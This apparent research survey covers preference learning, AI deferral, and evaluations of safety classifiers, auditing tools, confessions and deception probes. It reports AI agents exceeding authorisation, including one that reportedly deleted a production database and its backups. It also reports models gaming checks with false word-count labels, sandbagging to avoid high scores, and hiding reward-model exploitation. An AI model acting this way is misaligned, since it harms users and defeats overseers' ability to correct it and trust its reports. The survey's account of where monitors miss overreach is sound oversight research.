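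The argument is strongest for a very capable AI that can learn what it needs without much help. A system that learns slowly has reason to keep asking questions for a long time, and its designers could use that time to discover what they left out of its model. They would have to discover this themselves, because the AI would only ask about things already in the model.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

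Yudkowsky's AI learns what people want by watching them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot learn what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" treats behaviour as the product of two hidden things: a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases. Suppose a user refuses every request to delete a branch. She may want to keep her branches and choose sensibly, want them gone and reliably do the opposite of what she wants, or not care and refuse out of habit. All three explanations fit her behaviour perfectly, and any reward function can fit any behaviour if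 the AI can assume any planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour, as scientists usually do when many explanations fit the same data, doesn't help an AI work out what she wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as "she wants to do exactly what she does". A realistic explanation is far longer because it has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant numbers (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the simplest explanation also can't separate a person's real wants from their exact opposite, because reversing both the reward function (what she wants) and the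 planner (how she turns wants into actions) leaves her behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

An AI therefore needs some assumptions about human rationality that it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Their result doesn't rule out learning human values with modest assumptions of this kind, and they say it is no reason for despair. But it does affect deferral, because a person reaching for the off switch is evidence against the AI's plan only if people tend to press it for good reasons, and the designers have to supply that assumption.

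### How accurate must the assumptions be?

Most of this research assumes that people are noisily rational, but people make systematic mistakes. Anca Dragan, a Berkeley roboticist who co-wrote several of these papers, found with Chan and Critch in *Human irrationality* (2021) that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality does far more harm than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. An AI that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the distant one, which it would not conclude if it modelled her as short-sighted.

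Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in what the AI infers people want. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that it can when actions vary continuously. For any set of observed actions, and however close the AI's model is to the truth, there is a possible human whose wants are very different from those the AI infers. But this human is contrived, because the proof changes her behaviour at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe.

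Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues derive a reassuring limit:

expected squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between assumed and actual behaviour

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on what the person wants. The condition is roughly that as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Results from several simulated biases were consistent with the limit, as were data from ten people steering a spacecraft in the game *Lunar Lander*, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. The closer the assumed model was to these people's actual behaviour,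 the smaller the error in the inferred reward.

This is good news about only one part of the problem. Hong and colleagues assume that the AI's model can express the true reward and that the data are enough to identify it, so their limit doesn't cover missing features or the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The limit also applies only to the reward itself, and an AI that acts on a slightly wrong reward in an unfamiliar environment can still behave very badly.

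### Treating the stated goal as evidence

One way to deal with what designers forget is to treat the goal they write down as possibly incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Her reward function works when she tests it on maps of dirt and grass, but the robot then encounters lava, which she never thought about.

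If Alice chooses a robot's reward function using maps that contain no lava, a robot that takes the function literally may drive straight into lava when it later encounters some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot infer what Alice might have wanted, given that she chose this function for those maps. A function that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on them, so the robot treats that function as equally likely to be what she wanted. It therefore can't tell from her choice whether lava is bad.

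This uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if the robot is cautious. If it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the average is 0, and a robot that plans by the average will cross the lava whenever that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of possible reward functions and plan for the worst of them. Neth's objection to the off-switch game applies here, since an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may also turn down useful information.

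In simulations where 5% of the test map was lava, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no label for lava and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot did worse because it had to infer what Alice might have wanted from routes planned on the sorted map, which made it harder to work out what to be uncertain about.

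Unlike Milli and colleagues' test, this method can flag something that never came up while people were giving instructions. But the robot still needs a model that can at least approximately express the true reward. It also avoids everything unfamiliar, even something good like a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer instead, so the method would trigger deferral. The number of questions would then depend on how often the robot meets something new, whether or not it is harmful.

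Language models have changed the problem because they learn features without anyone having to list them. In a 2024 talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan, by then working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, said she used to worry that a robot told to clean a room wouldn't have learned that it should leave a carefully built house of cards standing. Google's Gemini models have learned this, she said. She now worries that developers train models towards a goal inferred from human feedback, and have no reliable way to make what the models have learned about people's wishes part of that goal.

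Dragan thinks asking the model directly is promising but not yet dependable. In her example, a model that had to explain its answer rejected a plan to make people falsely believe they were happy, but accepted the same plan when it could answer only yes or no. She also recommends keeping a range of possible goals open during training instead of a single estimate. This helps when a model picks up an accidental pattern, such as that people like emojis, but not when the feedback is consistently biased. A deferral-based design could use the model's knowledge without first building it into the goal, by using a detector that queries the model about whether people would object to a proposed action. A forgotten feature would then matter less, if the model's answers are accurate and don't change with the wording of the question.

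## How well do models recognise what people would object to?

Claude Code's auto mode is a working example of a detector that uses a language model to judge what a person would probably object to. Anthropic and a group of outside researchers have both measured how often it errs. Their results, like most others from 2026, concern actions that go beyond what the user intended. There is less evidence about values on which people differ, partly because wrong answers are harder to define.

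### Anthropic's measurements

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions that Claude Code had attempted for Anthropic's own employees. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third set was 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, for example by sending code to an untrusted server.

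The classifier has two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, answers yes or no without reasoning. If it blocks an action, a slower stage reads the same material, reasons about it step by step and can overturn the block.

| | False alarms, ordinary work | Misses, real overreach | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

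The slower stage overturns about 810 of the filter's 850 false alarms. It also overturns about one in nine of the filter's correct alarms about overreach, so the share of overreaching actions that get through rises from 6.6% to 17%. The share of data leaks that get through triples. Since the slower stage can only overturn alarms, it never catches anything the filter missed. Anthropic accepted more misses because a tool that wrongly blocked one harmless action in twelve would be tiresome to use.

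The 17% figure, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is imprecise because it comes from nine misses out of only 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample of all overreach, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 30%. (The filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of actions out of 52, and Anthropic does not explain it.) The figure for data leaks is more precise, at roughly 4% to 7%, but it is based on invented cases.

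The 52 actions include only overreach that somebody noticed, so they leave out any that escaped both the employee and the later checks. Actions that people overlook may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter, and a system usually does better on cases it was tuned on. Both problems suggest that the true miss rate is higher than the measured one.

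### Why the classifier misses overreach

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined occurred because the classifier interpreted the user's consent too broadly. Suppose a user tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of code changes proposed for colleagues to review), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the branch's history. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the user's remark as permission for it. In other cases, it treats the user's approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

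Anthropic's experiments with other designs suggest why this is hard to fix. A version that read only the agent's commands, not the user's messages, had the lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The classifier needs the user's messages to approve risky commands that the user wants, but it misreads those messages in most of its misses.

The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed these partly so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and a version that included them did worse on the overreach cases. But the classifier can then lack relevant facts. If the agent lists the jobs running on a shared computer and picks one to cancel, the classifier can't see the list, so it may not be able to tell whose job it is.

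Dragan's point that current models have learned a great deal about what people dislike is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The classifier has evidently learned that most programmers would object if an agent overwrote their colleagues' work, but it has to determine whether this user agreed to that in this session.

### An independent stress test

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. In response to these, the agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

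File edits that never reached the classifier account for 51 of those misses. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 64 of 91 conflicts (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 permitted actions (32%). Anthropic's false-alarm rate on ordinary work was 0.4%.

The classifier blocked 30% of the forbidden actions it checked and 32% of the permitted ones. Over the whole test, blocking three actions in ten at random would have separated authorised actions from unauthorised ones just as well. The results varied between chores. When asked to cancel jobs, auto mode stopped 15 of 32 forbidden actions and only 6 of 57 permitted ones, which is much better than chance. When asked to restart services, it stopped one of four forbidden actions and 13 of 40 permitted ones.

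Auto mode's classifier flagged more actions when the stakes were higher, but it was not much better at telling conflicts from harmless actions. For requests involving low-impact systems, it missed 88% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless actions. For high-impact systems, such as those a company's customers depend on, it missed 75% of conflicts and wrongly flagged 35% of harmless actions. Overall, the agent completed 33% of the tasks safely with auto mode, compared with 30% when nothing checked its actions.

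Anthropic's miss rate and the stress test's differ by 64 percentage points. Leaving out the file edits narrows the gap by 11 points. Most of the rest probably comes from the choice of cases. Every action in Anthropic's set had already seemed wrong to somebody. In the stress test, an action was forbidden if its target had the wrong ticket number, owner or environment. For example, a user who asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises only one job, but the queue contains others with almost the same name. To tell them apart, the classifier would need the kind of information that Anthropic's design withholds from it.

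Anthropic's 17% comes from the 52 selected cases, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a rate on production traffic, meaning everyday use. Neither study measured the miss rate in ordinary work. Measuring it would require searching many ordinary sessions for overreach that nobody had noticed at the time.

The stress test ran each request once, with one model, in early 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. It reported in August that it now gives the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks to test the change, and the classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The classifier also blocked 89%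 of the plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers had mostly approved. But these tests used malicious or obviously dangerous actions, and Anthropic did not publish a new figure for the 52 cases of overreach, so it is unclear whether the classifier has become better at judging consent.

Counting blocked actions would not answer that question. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if auto mode wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

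### Do agents notice gaps in their instructions?

The agent doing the task can also detect possible objections itself if it notices that its instructions leave something open and asks about it. In 2026, an agent was reportedly working on the staging environment of the company PocketOS, a test copy of its system. The agent's instructions didn't confine it to that copy, and it deleted the company's production database and backups.

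*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason for its benchmark, UnderSpecBench. The team, which overlaps with the one behind the stress test, wrote 69 tasks based on documented incidents and the known behaviour of software tools, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings differ in how clearly they state the action and its target, and in whether a mistake would be contained or spread to other people. Everything else stays the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour comes from the wording or from chance. The team tested five combinations of agent and model. In 56% to 68% of the runs in which the agent acted, it changed something it should have left alone or went further than the task required.

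Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly because the target was unclear. They were hardly any less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. In the off-switch game, a large possible loss is the best reason for a confident agent to ask, so agents that followed that reasoning would have asked more often as the stakes rose.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, measures noticing more directly. It takes 300 tasks that leading models can usually solve and introduces three to five gaps into each. The gaps are missing facts, ambiguous requests and contradictions. For example, a question about motor racing asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't say how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask for help at any time, and a language model playing the human supplies the missing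 fact if the question is about a real gap. Half of the tasks involve writing database queries and half involve changing software.

| Model | Gaps asked about: databases | Gaps asked about: software | Relevant questions: databases | Relevant questions: software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 24% | 55% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 27% | 54% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
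| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 35% | 54% | 26% |

Agents failed to ask about 39% to 86% of the gaps in their information, depending on the model and type of task, and many of the questions they did ask were irrelevant. They solved 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, but 1% to 39% when they had to ask for it. All four models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

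Trinh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases, so it could only read the request and ask questions. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Most of these gaps become visible only after work has begun, so a detector that checks a request once, at the start, would miss them.

An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed the gap. In some of the failures that Trinh and colleagues analysed, the model was confident but wrong, while in others it expressed uncertainty and went ahead anyway. These failures need different remedies because only the first is a failure to notice the gap. *Ambig-SWE*, another benchmark for programming agents, tests separately whether an agent detects that a request is incomplete, asks a useful question and makes good use of the answer.

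Newer models still rarely ask for clarification. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the background information or the limits on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work. In three of them, agents asked for clarification in 9% to 11% of runs on incomplete versions, and in the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 27%. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model.

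What agents ask about matters as much as how often they ask. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help by replacing the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result for the same task with full instructions. This raised the share of runs that finished the task within its limits from 13% to 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 34% to 37% when the limits were ambiguous. An agent has a reason to ask about a missing goal because it can't finish the task without one, but it can finish without asking about an unclear limit by ignoring it. With ambiguous limits, agents completed 72% of the tasks, almost as many as the 77% they completed with full instructions, but the share of runs that stayed within the limits fell from 99% to 47%.

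That pattern is bad for a design that relies on deferral, because the agent most needs to ask when it could carry on and do something people would reject. In the same benchmark, only 5% of runs respected the limits when the instructions left them out altogether. This figure deserves less weight and is not a miss rate in the usual sense, because an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule that nobody told it about.

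Some evidence suggests that agents could ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model with rewards for finding gaps and for asking relevant questions. The model improved at both and solved more tasks, and it also improved on a type of task it had not trained on. *Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that asked few questions on simple programming tasks and more on complex ones. The low rates above therefore seem to depend a good deal on how developers have trained and built these agents.

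### When people disagree

In all of these tests, somebody could write down in advance what the user had authorised or what information was missing, which is not possible for the two orderings of the hospital's waiting list.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts like this one in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They used language models to write about 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs, so being helpful conflicts with being accurate. The researchers gave the requests to 12 leading models of the time and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The models' answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000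 requests.

The team then tested whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Three models from different companies acted as judges, and each read the whole document. Of 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48%, Gemini 2.5 Pro with 37% and OpenAI's o3 with 36%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, but at these rates they would agree on about half by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.42.

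In one disagreement, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The judge o3 accepted the answer because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was itself inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such cases and concluded that most disagreements came from different readings of the rules rather than oversights.

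If models were used to detect value conflicts, the number of alarms would depend heavily on which model judged and how the designers combined the verdicts. Among the requests that most divided OpenAI's models, a majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7% of cases. When one judge's objection was enough, the figure was 49.4%. As with auto mode's two stages, the designers have to balance too many alarms against too few, but here they have no set of agreed cases to guide them.

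Disagreement between models might be a useful warning. The judges found fault with all five OpenAI models in 9.7% of the cases where the models' answers diverged most, but in only 0.7% of the cases where their answers were similar. The team read the divisive cases and found real conflicts between the rules. One rule requires a model to assume that users have good intentions, while others require it to withhold risky information, and for some requests it cannot do both.

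But models can give the same response to a question that divides people. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, which tells models to present views from across the range of opinion, but others would defend the refusal. A detector that looked for disagreement between these models would not have flagged it. Models from different companies tend to favour different values. Claude models, for instance, gave more weight to ethical responsibility, and OpenAI models to efficiency. Adding judges from several companies may therefore reveal more conflicts, but it doesn't make the panel representative of the public.

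The study compared models with one another and with a company's rules. It did not test whether a model can predict how a group of people would divide, as a detector of value disagreements would have to. Human judges would not necessarily have agreed with one another more than the models did. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which draws on the same line of research, notes that when the written principles conflict, the people who rank a model's answers for training have wide discretion over which principle to favour.

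### What counts as an error?

When people disagree about how to label a case, this limits the accuracy that even an ideal detector can achieve. Suppose 70% of people would object to an action, and the label comes from one person chosen at random. The best possible detector predicts an objection every time, and it will be "wrong" in 30% of such cases. If the researchers use the majority verdict of a larger panel, the limit rises:

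| Share of people who object | Highest possible accuracy: 1 labeller | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A larger panel brings the label closer to the truth if labellers differ only because some are careless. When their values differ, it only gives a better estimate of what the majority thinks. Measured accuracy then improves, but if three people in ten object, the labels no longer show it. A larger panel does not help when opinion is evenly split, because there is no majority to estimate.

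Wrong labels also matter more when conflicts are rare. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, where more than half of the actions were conflicts, changing all six labels that a human checker had disputed would lower the miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%. But consider a hypothetical test with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are real conflicts. If 5% of the conflicts and 5% of the harmless cases were mislabelled, 140 cases would be labelled as conflicts, of which 95 would be real and 45 harmless. A perfect detector would let the 45 harmless cases through, giving it a recorded miss rate of 32%. To confirm that a detector rarely misses a conflict, researchers would need labels with far fewer errors, and such labels are hardest to get for moral questions.

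For value disagreements, it makes more sense for the detector to predict what share of people would object. Its error is then the difference between the predicted and actual shares, which researchers can measure with a survey. A prediction that 40% of people would object to an ordering of the waiting list can be accurate regardless of which side is right. The hospital could then require a person to review any action that more than, say, a fifth of people would object to. This gives "error" a clear meaning again, but only relative to a particular group, since patients and doctors may object at different rates.

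Surveys also assume that each person has an answer to give. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some choices are hard even for one well-informed person because the options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Suppose a hospital manager finds neither ordering of the waiting list better than the other. If the two were equally good, a tiny improvement to one, such as slightly less paperwork, ought to settle the choice, but it usually doesn't. Chang says that a person has to settle such a choice by committing to one of the options.

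One could reply that one ordering is better and the manager just can't tell which. More information or thought might then reveal the answer, and a label could be right or wrong. If Chang is right, no label for such a case is correct, and a detector that predicts either choice has made no mistake. There would be no fact for a person to supply, but handing them the decision would still make sense because they have the authority to make the commitment.

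## Can a model tell that its own objective has gone wrong?

People can discover that a model's objective is wrong even if the model never notices. They need only an accurate description of the objective to compare with what they wanted. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, and the agent comes to aim at passing tests instead of writing programs that work. Its behaviour looks faultless when judged by that aim, but if the agent reports "I try to make the tests pass", its developers can see the problem.

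People can learn from a model that its objective has gone wrong only if the model has information about that objective and either reports it truthfully or someone else can extract it. Most experiments so far concern habits, such as flattering users, because researchers can plant a habit in a model and then check whether the model, or someone examining it, describes the habit correctly. Objectives are harder to study because different objectives can produce the same habit.

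### What models know about themselves

Some models can describe habits they acquired in training without having been trained to describe them. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, call this behavioural self-awareness. They reliably produced it with very little fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow task. But the ability was specific to each domain, so a model that describes one habit correctly may fail to describe another. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model with planted habits. Without special training, the models described those habits correctly less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better.

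A model may also repeat what it has read about itself. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted habits in some models by training them on example conversations, and in others by training them on 40,000 invented documents describing the habit. The models often admitted the habit when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. Even after that training, the models that had read the documents confessed more often than the others. A model in ordinary use is unlikely to have read an accurate account of its own faults.

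*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews an experiment that comes closer to testing knowledge of an objective. Researchers fine-tuned models to choose between options using randomly assigned weights for attributes such as the price and size of a flat. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The answers correlated with the true weights at 0.54 and 0.50, so they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Answers from models without the fine-tuning barely correlated with the weights (0.10 and −0.01), so the fine-tuned models' answers did not come from common sense about what people prefer.

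However, the fine-tuning may have stored a fact about the weights that the models later recalled without inspecting how they make decisions. A stored fact would be just as useful to developers while it stayed accurate, but later training could change the behaviour without updating the description.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can report on their internal states as they occur. Lindsey recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a model. He then added this pattern to the model's processing and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best injection strength and location, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported it before writing anything related to the concept, so they could not have inferred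 it from their own words. Lindsey stresses that models still fail most of the time and may invent the other details they give.

Models can also have this information without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally reported 0.3% of injections. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, and false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its internal states contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar gap in Google's Gemma 3. Suppressing the internal signal that makes the model refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

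False alarms matter because a model that often answers "yes" can seem perceptive without detecting anything. Before it was trained as an assistant, the same Gemma model reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

These experiments do not show that a model could notice a wrong objective. An injected pattern is a brief disturbance that doesn't fit its surroundings, while a wrong objective would be part of the model's normal processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed. In one study it cites, models judged whether sentences were grammatical, and a model's judgements matched its own probabilities for the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

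### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method for getting models to report their own misbehaviour. After answering a request, the model writes a "confession" that lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether its answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

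Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward. Even if a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should be likely to do so, because a model that cheated can show exactly how.

In one test, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which fooled a judge model that was bad at counting. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The confessions, which the same judge graded, became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%.

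The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports a false-negative rate of 4.4% in stress tests, describing false negatives as cases where the model broke a rule and then hid it. This could mean 4.4% of rule violations or 4.4% of all answers. Under the first reading, the model failed to confess 4.4% of its violations. Under the second, that share is higher. For example, if the model broke rules in a quarter of its answers, it failed to confess about 18% of violations.

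Many of these omissions may also have been honest mistakes. Barak and colleagues report that models are more likely to leave out a violation when they were genuinely confused than when they misbehaved on purpose. This is encouraging about honesty but less so about wrong objectives, because a model with a wrong objective resembles a confused one. If it has the wrong idea of what a good answer should achieve, it can list the wrong objectives at the start of its confession and truthfully report that it met them all. Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may answer people's questions honestly but not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

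They also compared confessions before and after training. Training made a model that had misbehaved more likely to say that it had therefore failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which models learned that a high score would prevent their release. Most of the apparent misses in that test were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a high score, which is the important part for someone trying to discover its objective.

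Confessions have a practical limit too, since they come after the answer. A deferral-based design would need the report before the agent deletes anything.

Other methods also train models to be open about their faults. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions also admitted hidden objectives. Its own method puts an honest "personality" in a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Because the adapter is switched off during the model's normal work, developers can make the personality as suspicious as they like without affecting that work.

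### Auditing for hidden objectives

If a model's own reports are unreliable, others can investigate it. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers described an auditing game using a model they had trained to exploit flaws in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated without being told the aim, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it. In a later game, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI, investigators who could only converse with models failed to identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

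Games like these need human experts, who can play only once because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the process with AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained to deny having it. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right.

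| Access in addition to ordinary chat | Auditor's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Records of standard test conversations | 30.9% |
| The model's internal states (best tool) | 44% |
| A helper model that writes many varied prompts (best tool) | 58.0% |
| An adapter trained to make models describe themselves | 59% |

The 44% and 59% come from Shenoy and colleagues, who used the same auditor and models.

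Giving the auditor more access did not always help. Records of standard tests made it slightly worse overall, because it pursued suspicions they raised instead of exploring for itself. Tools that read internal states sometimes found the right clue, but the auditor still failed to guess correctly. For example, when the auditor examined a model that cheated on tests, one tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor asked only general questions about coding.

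The way researchers planted the behaviour affected audit success as much as the choice of tools did. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had read documents about their behaviour, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly to deny it. Since nobody knows which group future models will resemble, the overall average poorly predicts how an audit of a new model would go.

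The success rates also don't measure false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has something to find, and the auditor always makes ten guesses, so the same procedure would produce ten suspicions about a model with nothing wrong with it.

This problem is serious for the adapter in the last row. Shenoy and colleagues trained it on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that attaching it to a new model makes that model describe its own behaviour. At least one of the descriptions was correct for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models. But a model with none of the behaviours in the adapter's training data still tends to describe itself as having some of them. Models known to be sandbagging said they were in 33.0% of responses, and comparable models that were not sandbagging said they were in 15.8%. The adapter's lead over other tools is also small. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best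 tool, but the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0%, which almost matches the adapter.

The adapter was also tried on a copy of the model from Anthropic's 2025 game. That model had 52 habits that all served its hidden aim of scoring well with the reward model. It reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without, but it never reported the aim itself. A person might infer the aim from the 16 habits, but the diagnosis would then depend on that person.

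### Reading internal states directly

A probe is trained to detect the patterns of internal activity that accompany a particular behaviour, usually deception, and can then monitor a model for them as it runs. Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen deceptive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

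A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified results scored an AUROC of 0.979 on records of work by Google's Gemini. It caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of harmless steps, but only 18.9% when the threshold was set to flag 1%. The probe read the internal states of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the records, so the result is little evidence of whether Gemini's own states represented the falsification.

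*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes of a model's internal states with the model's own reports. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than the agent's self-report did. It also flagged more than a separate monitoring model did, by 25 to 28 percentage points on the largest Qwen model in the study. The agents' internal states therefore contained useful information that the agents did not report.

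Probes often do worse on unfamiliar cases. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, describes probes that score above 0.96 on standard tests as extremely fragile when the material changes. Narrow training data appears to be the cause, since probes trained on more varied writing styles scored about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. This improvement may not extend to new kinds of deception, which are a bigger change than new writing styles.

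*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives less reason to expect that probes will detect new kinds of deception. The best single probe for all types raised the score by only 0.032 over a baseline. Matching probes to types of deception raised it by 0.108, but the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. In tests on artificial data, choosing in advance also often worked, provided the researchers knew which type of deception to expect.

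Deception probes are designed to detect when a model's output is something it represents internally as false. A model can have a wrong objective without producing such output. For example, a coding agent that treats passing tests as the goal can be truthful throughout, so even a perfect deception probe would not flag it.

### Readable reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If an agent writes "I can't solve this, so I'll make the tests pass another way", a monitor can read its aim. Unlike a confession, the reasoning may also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues gave monitors a model's confessions, its reasoning or both. On many tests of whether something had influenced an answer, monitors did worse with the confessions than with the reasoning.

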